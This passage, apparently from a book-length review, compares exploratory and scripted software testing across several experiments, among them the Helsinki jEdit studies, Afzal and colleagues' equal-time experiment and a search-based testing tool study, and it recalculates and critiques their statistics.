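Even with equal totals, the two approaches could be good at finding different kinds of defects, so Itkonen and Mäntylä classified every defect by severity, technical type and detection difficulty. A defect has difficulty 0 if it is obvious, such as a missing button. It has difficulty 1 if the tester must do one thing to reveal it, such as saving a file and noticing that part of the text is gone. Difficulty 2 takes a combination of two actions or inputs, and difficulty 3 takes three. The invented replace-all defect that left "tiger tiger cat" on the screen would be a 2, because it needs both several matches and a longer replacement.

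In the first experiment, exploration had found more of both the easiest defects (120 finds against 93) and the hardest (20 against 15). It had also found 19 usability problems against 5. None of the differences in difficulty was significant, and in the replication these leads disappeared. Each approach produced 7 finds of usability problems, and the test cases were slightly ahead on the hardest defects, by 16 to 12. The overall distributions were almost the same:

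| Share of finds in the replication | Exploring | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Difficulty 1 | 43.8% | 39.2% |
| Difficulty 2 | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Difficulty 3 | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Critical | 11.0% | 9.7% |
| Severe | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Normal | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| Minor | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Negligible | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The exploratory finds behind these percentages add up to 281, two more than you get from the average of 5.47 per student, but the difference is too small to matter.

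Itkonen and Mäntylä do not find the similarity very surprising. The same students tested the same kind of functions through the same screens, used the same manual as their main oracle and had learned the same techniques for choosing inputs. Practitioners who say that exploration finds different defects are usually comparing an experienced tester who explores with a less experienced one who follows somebody else's script. The Helsinki students had the same knowledge under both approaches, which makes the comparison fairer but removes one of the main reasons to expect different defects.

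### Why test cases led to more false reports

In both experiments, students filed significantly more false reports with test cases than when exploring. In the first experiment, they averaged 2.08 each with test cases and 1.03 when exploring. The averages were 1.64 and 1.00 in the first session and 2.50 and 1.05 in the second, so the difference did not depend on which approach came first. In the replication, students averaged 2.90 with test cases and 1.84 when exploring (p=0.006). The ratio fell from about 2 to 1.6, but the gap remained about one report per student.

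In the replication, false reports also made up a larger share of all reports with test cases (27.7 per cent) than with exploration (22.6 per cent), and this difference was significant too (p=0.018).

Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that test cases draw the tester's attention to individual mismatches. The tester compares the screen with the expected result, reports any mismatch and goes on to the next case without thinking about the cause. Suppose a defect makes the editor ignore the Match Case setting, and five test cases use that setting. A tester working down the list may report five failures. An exploratory tester who has seen the setting fail twice has a reason to try it by itself and file a single report. An error in a test case can also mislead the tester by making correct behavior look wrong.

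Itkonen and Mäntylä's explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it directly. It predicts that test cases should increase duplicate reports in particular. They could easily have checked this by breaking down the false reports by kind, but they counted all kinds together.

Itkonen and Mäntylä do have some evidence against the simpler explanation that weak students caused the problem. Students who filed more false reports with test cases also tended to find more real defects with them. The problem especially concerned Itkonen and Mäntylä because the students were running their own test cases and should have understood them. Misunderstandings could be more frequent in a company where one person writes the test cases and another runs them.

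False reports also take time that the experiments did not count. Someone has to read each one, try to reproduce it and discover that it duplicates another or describes correct behaviour. Counting that work would have lowered the measured efficiency of scripted testing slightly further.

### Coverage and the students' own impressions

After testing, the students rated how well they had covered each function, from "not covered at all" to "covered thoroughly". In both experiments, they thought they had covered the functions better with test cases. The difference was small in the first experiment (p=0.035) and larger in the replication (p=0.001).

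Nobody measured the actual coverage, for example by recording which functions the students had used or which parts of the code their tests had run. The nearest available check is the number of defects found, and a feeling of better coverage was not a reliable sign of finding more. In both experiments, the students felt they had better coverage with test cases, but they found slightly fewer defects that way in the first experiment and slightly more in the replication. They may still have been right about the coverage both times, since a tester can use a function and miss a defect in it.

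Test cases probably produce that feeling because a student who has ticked off 30 of them can see what she has done, whereas after exploring she has to judge from memory and rough notes. When the students described problems in their own words, 10 to 20 per cent mentioned poor coverage, about equally often for both approaches. Itkonen had earlier interviewed people at three companies that used exploratory testing, and they named coverage as its biggest shortcoming. They found it hard to decide what to test in the limited time and to keep track of what had already been tested. Charters and session reports address this difficulty.

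The students were no better at judging which approach had found more defects. In the first experiment, they rated test cases as more useful for finding defects, and in the replication they leaned towards exploration (p=0.066), but both times they had found slightly fewer defects with the approach they preferred. Individually, though, students who rated their test cases highly had tended to find more defects with them in both experiments. Ratings of exploration had no such link to defects found in the first experiment and only a weak one in the replication.

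The answers in the first experiment had been mainly about the lack of time. Without the time limit, the students wrote more about the approaches themselves. They had trouble deciding how much to write when they used test cases. Some thought their test cases were too detailed, and others thought theirs were not detailed enough. Some had tried to test too much in a single case, while others had written many small cases that repeated nearly the same steps.

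In exploratory testing, the students disliked stopping to keep a log and did not know how detailed it should be. Many found it hard to invent tests on the spot, especially for combinations of settings. The course had taught them pairwise testing, which means choosing tests so that, for any two settings, every combination of their values occurs at least once. Three on/off settings need only four well-chosen tests instead of all eight, but choosing those four is much easier on paper than during a session. Some students felt lost because they did not know what to test next.

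Three to four times as many students said they needed to know jEdit better for exploratory testing as said so for scripted testing. Many thought they should have read the manual before exploring, as they had done to write test cases for the functions they tested with scripts. Some of the time recorded as writing test cases was therefore spent learning the editor, and a little of that study would have helped the exploratory testing too.

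### The order of the tasks

In the replication, the students could choose which approach to use first, and 48 of the 51 ran their test cases before exploring. They had just written the test cases, so it was natural to start with them. By the time they explored, a typical student had already spent more than 19 hours on jEdit. Although the functions she explored were different, she had already learned how the editor behaves and how to recognise and report its defects.

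This could have helped exploration. Itkonen and Mäntylä point out that the order could also have harmed it, because the students may have been tired or short of time after so much work on the test cases. Fatigue might partly explain why they explored for only 4.58 hours. The size of either effect is unknown, and only three students worked in the other order, which is too few for a comparison.

Alternating the order, as in the first experiment, solves only part of the problem. All 79 students, including those who explored first, had written their test cases before the first session. This meant they had spent about seven hours with the manual and the ordinary version of jEdit, though they had concentrated on the functions in the other set. Neither experiment shows what students would find if they explored the editor without that preparation. The hours recorded for exploration leave it out,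 so they probably underestimate the time a team that had never seen the program would need. Such a team could become familiar with the editor without writing a full set of test cases, but doing so would still take some time.

### Bolton's critique

B.J. Rollison, a testing specialist who spoke and wrote about exploratory testing, had been citing the 2007 paper. Michael Bolton thought Rollison was misrepresenting it and examined it in detail on DevelopSense. Bolton advocated exploration and could have used the results to support his position, but he concluded that the study had too many problems for that.

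He considered the handling of preparation time the most serious problem. The paper was called *Defect Detection Efficiency*, but its main comparison covered only the 90-minute sessions, so by the definitions used here it measured effectiveness in a fixed time rather than efficiency. The seven hours of writing did not appear until the eighth of its ten pages. Itkonen and Mäntylä fully answered this objection in the replication. They reported the writing time separately and calculated efficiency with and without it, for both the new data and the old.

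Bolton also objected that the testers were novices. Of the 79 students, 63 had never worked in testing and only four had received any training in it before the course. He compared the study to an experiment on novice jugglers, who would probably drop about as many knives as balls. In the discussion below the article, a commenter whom Bolton identifies as Cem Kaner made the same point, arguing that a researcher could measure perfectly how a hundred kittens explore and still learn nothing about software testers. The commenter added that he had not read the paper and was commenting only on the debate.

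The objection is a sound reason to limit what the results apply to, but it does not show that results from experienced testers would have favoured exploration. Novices wrote the test cases as well as running them, so inexperience weakened the scripted approach too. A company, by contrast, can have an expert write test cases for novices to run. One reader replied to Bolton that computer science students know how an application should work and are not comparable to people off the street. The objection applies almost equally to the replication. A larger share of its students, 43 per cent, had professional testing experience, but those students averaged less than a year and a half of it. Itkonen and Mäntylä say that their students represent testers with less than two years in the industry.

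Bolton noted that the 2007 paper mentioned training in test design but none specifically in exploration. According to the replication paper, however, students in both experiments had one 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing and studied the subject on their own. They also had three hours of lectures on test-design techniques and their purpose, and 45 minutes on writing test cases. There is no record that the course gave them practice in exploration with feedback from an experienced tester. Their test sessions also did not end with a debriefing, as they would have in the Bachs' system.

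The students did have a charter, which in the replication listed the functions to test, the viewpoint to take (a typical user's), and the techniques to apply. Under Ghazi and colleagues' classification, that is medium exploration, not freestyle. The charter also excluded testing for problems in the environment, such as very low memory. Bach found the fault in his photo editor by restricting its memory, but a student might have thought a similar test was against the rules.

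Two of Bolton's other complaints remain unanswered. He wanted to know how the students had explored. The researchers could not tell, so in the 2007 paper they assumed that the students had worked ad hoc. Bolton asked why they had not watched the students or questioned them afterwards. In the replication, Itkonen and Mäntylä again neither observed the testing nor asked about the students' methods in the questionnaire. They argue that this does not affect the comparison of results with and without test cases. That is true of the totals, but it is still unknown whether the students used what one test revealed to design the next.

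He also objected that the researchers measured only defects. Testers may also discover new risks, find obstacles to the project or investigate one important defect instead of several small ones. Itkonen makes a similar point in favour of scripted testing, calling the comparison of hours "not completely fair" because test cases also help people to manage and track testing, a benefit that could not appear in a short experiment. The students also could not reuse their test cases on a later version.

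The results also come from one program, which has many defects and familiar functions. Itkonen and Mäntylä counted 19 defects in about 3,000 lines of code for searching and replacing. They consider this rate comparable to that of commercial software at or shortly before release, but warn against applying their results to software with very few defects left.

Bolton asked what else the exploratory testers might have found with another seven hours. The replication provides only weak evidence on this. Students who spent longer running test cases tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45), but time spent exploring had almost no correlation with defects found (0.025). Extra exploration may have revealed few additional defects, or the students who took longest may have been less skilled and would have found even fewer if they had stopped earlier. The students also chose when to stop. To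 answer Bolton's question, researchers would have to give both groups the same total time, with the exploratory testers spending all of it on testing and the others dividing it between writing and running test cases.

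## The experiment that gave both methods the same total time

In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues ran the kind of comparison needed to answer Bolton's question, though with much less time than he had in mind. They gave every tester 90 minutes in total. The scripted group had to write and run its test cases in that time, while the exploratory group could start testing at once. Both groups tested jEdit, the program used in the earlier work. The paper, whose six authors included Itkonen, appeared in *Empirical Software Engineering* online in 2014 and in print in 2015.

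The 35 exploratory testers found 292 defects, an average of 8.34 each, while the 35 scripted testers found 64, an average of 1.83 each. In Helsinki, the difference between the two approaches was always less than one defect per student.

### The testers and their instructions

Of the 70 testers, 46 were students on a master's course in software verification and validation. Afzal and colleagues selected them by their marks, excluding the bottom 35 per cent of the class. The other 24 were practitioners from three companies, two in Europe and one in Asia. The practitioners had four years of testing experience on average, compared with less than four months for the students.

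Each person used only one approach, so unlike the Helsinki students, they could not carry over what they had learned from one session to the next. But this meant the two groups had different people in them, and one group may have been more capable than the other.

Everyone tested the file and basic editing functions of Helsinki's set A, with the same 25 seeded defects. Both groups used jEdit's manual as their oracle and were told to use the same techniques for choosing inputs. They received the relevant material a day early but learned which approach they would use only when the session began, so nobody could write test cases in advance.

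The scripted testers filled in a template with columns for the function, its priority, a description, the inputs, the expected results and the outcome. The exploratory testers received a charter and could keep their log in any readable form. The charter listed the functions to test and advised testers to try invalid inputs and things a user might do wrong, and to look for ways the functions might interact. The list of materials includes the charter only for the exploratory group. Unless the general instructions gave the scripted testers similar hints, the exploratory group had some help in finding defects besides its freedom to choose tests on the spot.

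### Where the gap came from

A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Afzal and colleagues report that the difference of 6.51 defects is 2.07 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. One standard deviation is therefore 6.51 / 2.07, or about 3.15 defects. With 35 people in each group, the standard error is 3.15 × √(2/35), or about 0.75. The true advantage of exploring in these conditions is therefore probably between 5 and 8 defects per person, a confidence interval like those for the Helsinki experiments.

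| | Exploring | Scripts |
|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 23 testers | 23 testers |
| Defects in all | 172 | 33 |
| Average per person | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Median | 6 | 1 |
| **Practitioners** | 12 testers | 12 testers |
| Defects in all | 120 | 31 |
| Average per person | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Median | 9 | 2.5 |

The Helsinki figures for set A help to explain the gap. In 90 minutes, the students there found 6.28 defects by exploring and 5.36 by running test cases they had already written. The students in the new experiment found slightly more by exploring, 7.5, but only 1.4 with scripts. The gap grew mainly because the scripted count fell, and the obvious reason is that the testers now had to write their test cases within the same 90 minutes.

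By a rough calculation, the time lost to writing test cases could account for the whole difference. The Helsinki students who ran ready-made test cases on set A found about 3.6 defects per hour. At that rate, finding 1.4 defects takes about 24 minutes. If the new students were equally quick, they spent about 66 minutes writing test cases and 24 running them. That split is believable, but Afzal and colleagues do not report how the testers divided the session. The Helsinki students had also spent about seven hours on their test cases, which were presumably better than anything written in an hour.

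The amount of text is harder to fit into this explanation. Scripted testers handed in an average of 50 lines and exploratory testers 40, both with screenshots, and ten extra lines would not take an hour to type. But the exploratory testers used much of their text to describe defects they had found, while the scripted testers had to work out each test and look up its expected result before they knew whether it would reveal anything. Most of the extra time probably went into that planning. Afzal and colleagues suggest two other possibilities, that exploratory testers covered more functions or that following a detailed plan affects how people think, but say their data cannot show which explanation is right.

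Since both groups had the same total time, the ratio of 4.6 to 1 applies to efficiency as well as effectiveness. Exploration found 5.6 defects per hour and scripted testing found 1.2. In Helsinki, exploration was ahead by a similar factor once the writing time was counted, so the two sets of results agree more closely than their headline figures do.

### Students and practitioners

Bolton had objected that the Helsinki testers were novices. The practitioners in this experiment had professional experience, and they also found far more defects by exploring than with scripts. They found about 2.5 more defects per person than the students when exploring and 1.2 more with scripts.

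Afzal and colleagues conclude that students and practitioners did not differ with either approach, because neither comparison was statistically significant (p=0.07 for exploring and 0.15 for scripts). This is the same mistake as in Helsinki, since an experiment with only 12 practitioners in each group could easily have missed a real effect of experience.

They also describe the difference as small, but it is medium by the thresholds they cite. Their statistic, Â12, is here the chance that a randomly chosen student finds more defects than a randomly chosen practitioner, counting a tie as half. For exploration it was 0.31, so the practitioner comes out ahead 69 per cent of the time. The thresholds are 0.56 for a small effect, 0.64 for a medium one and 0.71 for a large one, so the effect of experience on exploration was medium and close to large. For scripts the practitioner comes out ahead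 65 per cent of the time, which is also a medium effect.

The students may have looked relatively good because of how they were selected. They were among the better students in their class, had just studied test design and knew text editors as well as anyone. Afzal and colleagues mention all of this, and add that practitioners might have drawn more on their experience with more time.

### Do exploratory testers find harder defects?

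Afzal and colleagues also graded the defects by how hard they were to detect, on the same scale from 0 to 3 as in Helsinki. They conclude that exploratory testing is more effective at revealing hard-to-find defects.

| Detection difficulty | Exploring | Share | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (visible at once) | 73 | 25% | 22 | 35% |
| 1 (one input or action) | 117 | 40% | 27 | 44% |
| 2 (two combined) | 72 | 25% | 11 | 18% |
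| 3 (three or more combined) | 30 | 10% | 2 | 3% |
| **Total** | 292 | | 62 | |

Exploration found more defects at every level, as would be expected when it found more than four times as many in all. But defects that needed two or more conditions also made up a larger share of its finds, at 35 per cent against 21 per cent for scripted testing.

To support the claim, the paper reports a t-test with a p-value of 0.021. You get that value if you treat the four exploratory totals in the table (73, 117, 72 and 30) as one group of measurements and the four scripted totals as the other, as if the experiment had eight participants. Even then, the test shows only that the exploratory totals are generally larger, not that the two approaches found different shares of hard and easy defects. If the scripted testers had found exactly a fifth as many defects as the exploratory testers at every level, the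 shares would be identical, but the same t-test would give a p-value of about 0.02. Swapping the exploratory total for the easiest defects with the one for the hardest would not change the p-value at all.

A test of two proportions compares the shares directly:

1. Exploratory testers made 102 of their 292 finds at difficulty 2 or 3, or 34.9 per cent. Scripted testers made 13 of 62, or 21.0 per cent. The difference is 14.0 percentage points.
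2. Together they made 115 of 354 finds at these levels, or 32.5 per cent.
3. If the approaches did not differ, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.325 × 0.675 × (1/292 + 1/62)), which is about 6.5 points.
4. The difference divided by its standard error gives z = 2.13, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

This z value is just past the usual threshold of 1.96, and the calculation treats every find as independent. The finds were not independent, because each exploratory tester contributed about eight. A tester who likes combining features may report six hard defects in one session, and these count as six separate pieces of evidence even though they largely reflect one person's habits. Allowing for this would normally increase the standard error, and an increase of only 9 per cent would bring z below 1.96.

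The result also depends on which of the paper's tables you use. The table above has 62 scripted defects instead of 64. When Afzal and colleagues break the scripted defects down by difficulty separately for students and practitioners, the totals are 27 and 24, or 51 in total. Those tables contain no scripted defects of difficulty 3, although the combined table has two. With 51 defects, z falls to 1.87 and the difference is no longer significant, even before allowing for the same tester finding several defects.

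Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with how exploratory testers think. People tend to notice easy defects first, whatever their approach. If the scripted testers had less than half an hour left to run tests, they would mostly have found easy defects, and exploratory testers stopped at the same point might have found similar ones. In the Helsinki replication, where students had as much time as they wanted, the scripted approach produced a slightly larger share of hard defects. The scripted testers' defect form had a column for the time of each find. With times from the exploratory logs as well, one could check whether each exploratory tester's first two defects were any harder than those found with scripts.

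### Severity and type

The evidence on severity is better. Severe and critical defects made up 45 per cent of those found by exploratory testing and 26 per cent of those found by scripted testing.

| Severity | Exploring | Share | Scripts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 13 | 4% | 9 | 15% |
| Minor | 49 | 17% | 12 | 19% |
| Normal | 99 | 34% | 25 | 40% |
| Severe | 108 | 37% | 14 | 23% |
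| Critical | 23 | 8% | 2 | 3% |

The paper again compares the category totals with a t-test (p=0.048), which has the same weakness. A test of the two proportions gives z = 2.8, and the standard error would have to be about 40 per cent larger to make the difference insignificant. The result is stronger using the separate tables for students and practitioners, in which the scripted testers found no critical defects.

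This finding conflicts with the first Helsinki experiment, where exploratory testing's lead came entirely from less serious defects. The most likely reason is again the shortage of time. Afzal and colleagues suggest that people who had to write and run test cases so quickly could not concentrate on the functions where failure would matter most.

The approaches differed most in the types of defects they revealed. Missing functions, poor performance and technical failures such as crashes made up 59 per cent of the exploratory finds but 19 per cent of the scripted ones. One performance defect made the editor stop accepting characters after the user typed a few quickly. One technical failure was an error caused by holding down the right arrow key. A tester who works in the editor for 90 minutes can come across both without looking for them, but a test designer going through the manual is unlikely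 to write a step that involves typing fast.

However, that pattern may come from very few defects. The counts are totals across testers, so a single defect that all 35 exploratory testers noticed would account for 35 of the 62 performance finds. A list of distinct defects, with the number of testers who found each, would show whether it does.

User interface and usability problems made up 31 per cent of the faults that scripted testing found, against 12 per cent for exploratory testing. Afzal and colleagues had expected exploratory testing to have the larger share, since such faults are easy to see and test cases usually concentrate on functions. The exploratory testers still found more of them, 36 to 19.

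### False reports

The paper's figures for false reports contradict each other. Its totals are 27 for exploration and 44 for scripts, or 0.77 and 1.26 per person. But its breakdown by group attributes 35 false reports to the students who explored and 9 to the practitioners, which makes 44. For scripts the breakdown is 37 and 7, also 44. If the breakdown is right, the two approaches produced the same number. Somebody may have copied a wrong figure for the students who explored, since 18 instead of 35 would give the published total of 27.

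Afzal and colleagues call the approaches comparable on this point because the difference between 27 and 44 was not significant (p=0.522). For whoever has to check the reports, the share of false ones matters more than their number. The scripted testers filed 108 reports that revealed 64 defects, so about 41 per cent were false. For exploration, the share was 8 per cent using the lower figure and 13 per cent using the higher. This gap is much wider than the one Itkonen and Mäntylä found in their replication. Part of the gap arises because the scripted testers found so few real defects, but a developer would still have wasted much of the time spent on their reports.

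These discrepancies do not change the main result. The exploratory testers found more than four times as many defects as the scripted testers, whether the scripted count is 64, 62 or 51. But the discrepancies make the finer comparisons less reliable, because moving a few defects from one category to another can change the conclusion.

### The unused test cases

Unlike the exploratory testers, the scripted testers ended the session with written tests and expected results that a colleague could run on the next version. The comparison includes all the time they spent writing these tests but not the benefit of reusing them. If the rough division of time above is right, repeating the tests would take about 24 minutes instead of 90. Whether that saving would justify the hour of writing depends on how often the developers change the program and how often a change breaks something that used to work.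 Afzal and colleagues did not test a second version, and they consider it unproven that exploratory testers can do regression testing better by varying their tests.

The length of the session favoured exploration too. Jonathan Bach recommended ninety minutes for a normal exploratory session, but nobody has proposed it as a sensible time for designing and running a test suite. Afzal and colleagues would have preferred longer sessions, but they could not ask companies to release their staff for many hours, and they feared tired testers would spoil the results.

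They therefore restrict their conclusion to situations where testing time is strictly limited. A tester who has a few hours to test an unfamiliar program and no existing test cases is in much the same position as the people in this experiment, and should explore. The result is much less useful to a company deciding whether to build a set of test cases for a product it will maintain for ten years.

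## Comparisons on phones, specifications and other software

jEdit was easy to explore because anyone who uses a computer knows roughly what a text editor should do. Four other comparisons used software that testers had to learn first, such as smart-TV applications, phone features and control systems. In one, 30 professional testers found clearly more defects with test cases than by exploring.

### Professional testers in Wrocław

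For *Analysis of Exploration Testing Approach and Conclusions from Implementation in Software Development* (2020), Kędziora, Kałwak and colleagues recruited 15 testers from each of two software companies in Wrocław, Poland. Just over half had two years' experience or less, and the most experienced had about 11 years. The researchers randomly assigned ten testers to each of three products that none of the testers had worked with before.

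Each tester had a ten-minute introduction and then explored the product for 15 minutes with a card that, like a charter, named the functions to examine. After a short break, they spent 15 minutes running a prepared list of test cases for the same product.

| Average defects per tester | Exploring | Test cases | Found only by exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sports-video application for smart TVs, early version | 2.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
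| B: browser engine for smart TVs, almost finished | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| C: program for checking smartphone hardware, often changed | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Across all three products, testers averaged 3.7 defects with test cases and 2.3 by exploring. Kędziora and colleagues call exploration slightly less effective, but testers found about 60 per cent more defects with test cases. The researchers did not test whether the difference was significant, and they describe the results as illustrative.

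The order of the sessions favoured the test cases. Everyone explored first, so by the time they ran the test cases they had already practised on the product and may have seen some of its defects. The testers also received the test cases ready-made, whereas in the experiment by Afzal and colleagues the scripted group had to write its own during the session. The original lists were too long for 15 minutes, so Kędziora and colleagues shortened them, but they do not explain how they chose which cases to keep. If they kept the ones most likely to fail, testers could go straight to the defects by following the lists.

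In the first Helsinki experiment, exploration did slightly better even without counting the time spent writing test cases, but the students there had much longer sessions and already knew jEdit. The Wrocław testers, some of whom found one defect or none, had to learn the product while exploring it, in a third of the time the Bachs allowed for a short session. Their results are therefore better evidence of what happens when people explore an unfamiliar program with almost no preparation.

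Twenty-seven of the 30 had used test cases on every project they had worked on, while only 17 had any experience of exploratory testing. The group rated exploratory testing as harder than using test cases on all three products.

The results for products A and B are only weak evidence against the usual advice to explore when specifications are poor. The testers rated A's documentation 1.8 out of 5 and B's 4.2, but exploratory testing fell furthest behind scripted testing on A and almost matched it on B. However, somebody had already managed to write test cases for A despite its documentation. Product B was also a mature program with regular automated regression testing, so it probably had few defects left for either approach to find.

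Exploration revealed defects that the lists of test cases could not have revealed. These made up 36 per cent of the defects that exploration found, and adding them to the defects found with test cases raises that total by 22 per cent. But finding them took another 15 minutes of testing. The testers might have found as many additional defects by spending that time on the test cases that the researchers had cut.

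### Two phone features at Motorola

In model-based testing, a program generates the test cases from a formal description of how the software should behave. *An Experimental Evaluation of Approaches to Feature Testing* (do Nascimento and Machado, 2007) compared this with exploratory testing on two small mobile-phone features, as part of a research project with Motorola. The experiment was probably student work, since Machado supervised do Nascimento's master's dissertation, *Abordagens para Avaliação Experimental de Teste Baseado em Modelos de Aplicações Reativas* (2008).

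One person did all the testing, first with the generated test cases and then by exploring the same features. Other teams had already tested both features and fixed the defects they found. Do Nascimento and Machado chose such features to see whether either approach would find defects that normal testing had missed.

| Minutes | Feature A, generated tests | Feature A, exploring | Feature B, generated tests | Feature B, exploring |
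|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 127 | 78 | 146 | 77 |
| Running tests | 10 | 37 | 22 | 39 |
| Analysing results | 0 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| **Total** | 137 | 128 | 168 | 128 |
| Defects found | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only defect was at the lowest level of do Nascimento and Machado's severity scale, which is for problems that do not affect the customer, such as a bad layout. They admit that one defect is no basis for generalising, but still conclude that exploration produced better results. Afzal and colleagues repeat that conclusion in their review of earlier research, without mentioning that it rests on one tester and one trivial defect.

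The times are a little more informative. Exploration took 7 per cent less time than the generated tests on feature A and 24 per cent less on feature B, and all of the difference was in preparation. Part of the preparation for the generated tests was rewriting the requirements in a form the program could read, which a company would avoid if it wrote them that way from the start. The tester had also worked through the requirements for the model, about 40 pages for each feature, before exploring, and so had less left to learn.

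Phone makers test a feature several times during its development, so the time needed to repeat the tests also matters. Running the generated tests again on both features would take about 33 minutes. Exploring both again for as long as before, and analysing the results, would take 101 minutes. After two rounds, the total would be 338 minutes for the generated tests and 357 for exploration, so exploration would no longer be faster. This assumes that the requirements stay the same. If they change, somebody has to update the model, while an explorer can try the new version straight away.

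The generated tests covered all the written requirements, but the explorer brought the phone into more of its possible states, which exposed the defect. The explorer also used the phone for 76 minutes, compared with 33 for the generated tests, so the extra states may be due to the extra time.

do Nascimento and Machado propose using exploration first and generated tests in later rounds. A program would record what the explorer did, and the record would help to build the model. They had not yet tried this combination.

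### Simulating specifications in Ulm

Engineers who design control systems sometimes write the specification as a model that a computer can run, so they can test it before anyone writes the final program. In 2002, Frank Houdek, Thilo Schwinn and Dietmar Ernst published an experiment with students that compared ways of checking such models. In their summary of the results, Afzal and colleagues report that trying out the model ad hoc took less effort than the other techniques and was equally effective. They also report that no single technique found a majority of the defects, and only 44 per cent were found by more than one technique.

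Houdek, Ernst and Schwinn (1998), in *Prüfen von C-Code und Statemate/Matlab-Spezifikationen*, had earlier described what appears to be the same experiment. Six students on a practical course at the University of Ulm worked in pairs on models of six systems, including an answering machine, a lift and a car's cruise control. The pairs changed technique each week, so that each used all three:

- **Inspection:** Both students read the model on their own, without running it, and then discussed its defects in a meeting.
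- **Systematic testing:** Each student derived test cases and expected results from a written description of the system, ran them, and added more cases to cover parts of the model not yet used.
- **Ad hoc simulation:** Each student ran the model with inputs chosen by intuition and experience, then wrote a report on the defects.

Ad hoc simulation is close to freestyle exploration. The main difference is that students were not instructed to use one result to choose the next input, although they were free to.

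Houdek and colleagues expected ad hoc simulation to find far fewer defects than the other techniques, but it did not. They describe the differences in the share of defects found as small. However, their statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the three techniques were equal on this measure, and also on effort and defects per hour. This casts doubt on the claim that the techniques were equally effective, at least if the 2002 article used the same data. The test result is also questionable because all the data came from the same six people.

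The saving in effort is more believable but has ordinary causes. Houdek and colleagues point out that ad hoc simulation needed one person where inspection needed two, and that it involved less planning and documentation than systematic testing. The modelling tools also made systematic testing unusually laborious. In one tool, the students had to enter every input's value at each point in time, even if it had not changed. The other recorded which parts of the model had run, but in a form so hard to read that the students could hardly use it. Better tools would have reduced the effort of systematic testing, and so would reusing the test cases, which the students ran only once.

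With so few students, one person's attitude can also affect an average. In another part of the course, on testing C programs, one group spent much less time testing than the other. Houdek and colleagues put this down mainly to poor motivation.

Chance alone could produce a figure like 44 per cent, so the figure does not by itself show that each technique is good at finding its own kind of defect. Suppose that each of the three techniques independently finds a random 45 per cent of the defects. Exactly two techniques would then find 3 × 0.45² × 0.55, or 33.4 per cent, of the defects, and all three would find 0.45³, or 9.1 per cent. In total, about 42.5 per cent would be found by at least two techniques.

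Some real defects are easier to find than others, and every technique tends to catch the easy ones. That should push the overlap above 43 per cent, so the techniques may have specialised a little. But people using the same technique can also find different defects. For at least one of the models, the two inspectors found no defects in common. To show that the techniques cause the difference, researchers would have to compare the overlap between techniques with the overlap between two people using the same technique.

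Houdek and colleagues also recommend combining simulation with inspection. They suggest running a short simulation to get to know the system, then inspecting the model and writing down questions about how it behaves when running, and finally simulating it again to answer them. They estimated that this would find considerably more defects for little extra effort, but had not yet tested it.

### Exploring by hand and with a search program

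A computer can also do some of the exploring. In search-based testing, a program generates inputs, runs the software on them and scores the resulting behaviour. It then varies the inputs and keeps the variations that score better. Like an exploratory tester, the program uses earlier results to choose its next tests, but a person has to define which behaviour scores well.

*Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (2015) describes an experiment with a search-based testing tool that lets the tester steer the search. The researchers, who had developed the tool, recruited 58 master's students at the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden. The students tested k-means clustering, a method that divides a set of points into a chosen number of groups. The tool scored each test on six measures, such as how clearly the groups were separated and how many steps the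 calculation took. The students used sliders to set the importance of each measure, looked at the tests the tool produced, and then readjusted the sliders.

Each student used the tool for 45 minutes and explored by hand for another 45, in random order. When exploring by hand, they moved points around on the screen, chose the number of groups, ran the program and looked at the result. With both methods, they had to save a set of tests that covered a wide range of interesting behaviour.

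The researchers then sorted the saved tests into six regions of similar behaviour.

| Region | Tests from the tool | Tests made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 502 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,392 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 293 |
| 4 | 2,200 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 75 |
| 6 | 0 | 58 |
| **Total** | 4,154 | 461 |

Each method reached two regions that the other missed. Those regions contain 46 per cent of the tool's tests and 29 per cent of the manual tests. The researchers chose the number of regions arbitrarily, but other analyses of the same tests also showed that the two methods concentrated on different behaviour.

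Much of the difference comes from how the tool searches. It always pushed each measure in one direction, such as towards fewer steps, and discarded tests that scored badly. A student working by hand could deliberately arrange the points to be hard to separate, which the tool would have scored badly. The tests made by hand were far fewer but more varied. Many of the tool's tests were probably close variations of one another.

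The researchers also ran the search without human steering, weighting all six measures equally. Steering changed which tests the tool produced, but on the whole the steered tests scored worse. The researchers had expected this, because a search does best when its goals stay fixed. They argue that steering is still needed because testers rarely know at the start which goals matter most.

After the first session, students who had used the tool reported more mental demand and more effort than those who had worked by hand. After the second session, when everyone had tried both methods, only the difference in effort was still significant. Students did not find the tool significantly more frustrating, and they thought they had done about equally well with both methods.

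None of this shows which method finds more defects, because the researchers did not count any. They cite earlier research linking more varied tests to more defects, but say that their own experiment cannot confirm it. They also did not include a scripted group. Since they were evaluating their own tool with students who mostly had no industrial experience, their view that it would be a useful addition to a company's testing needs independent confirmation. The table is better evidence, and it also shows a weakness of exploring by hand. Fifty-eight people each spent 45 minutes looking for varied behaviour, but two of the six regions had no saved tests.

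## Who tests and how many: knowledge, skill and group size

In the Helsinki replication, the number of defects found depended more on who was testing than on whether they explored or used test cases. Students averaged 0.59 more defects with test cases, but individual counts had a standard deviation of more than 2 with either approach. Some of that spread was luck, but luck would not explain why students who found many defects with one approach also tended to find many with the other. Itkonen and Mäntylä's published figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the two counts. On that basis, the lasting differences between students had a standard deviation of about 1.4 defects, more than twice the difference between the approaches. These include differences in motivation and hours spent as well as skill.

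### Testers in three companies

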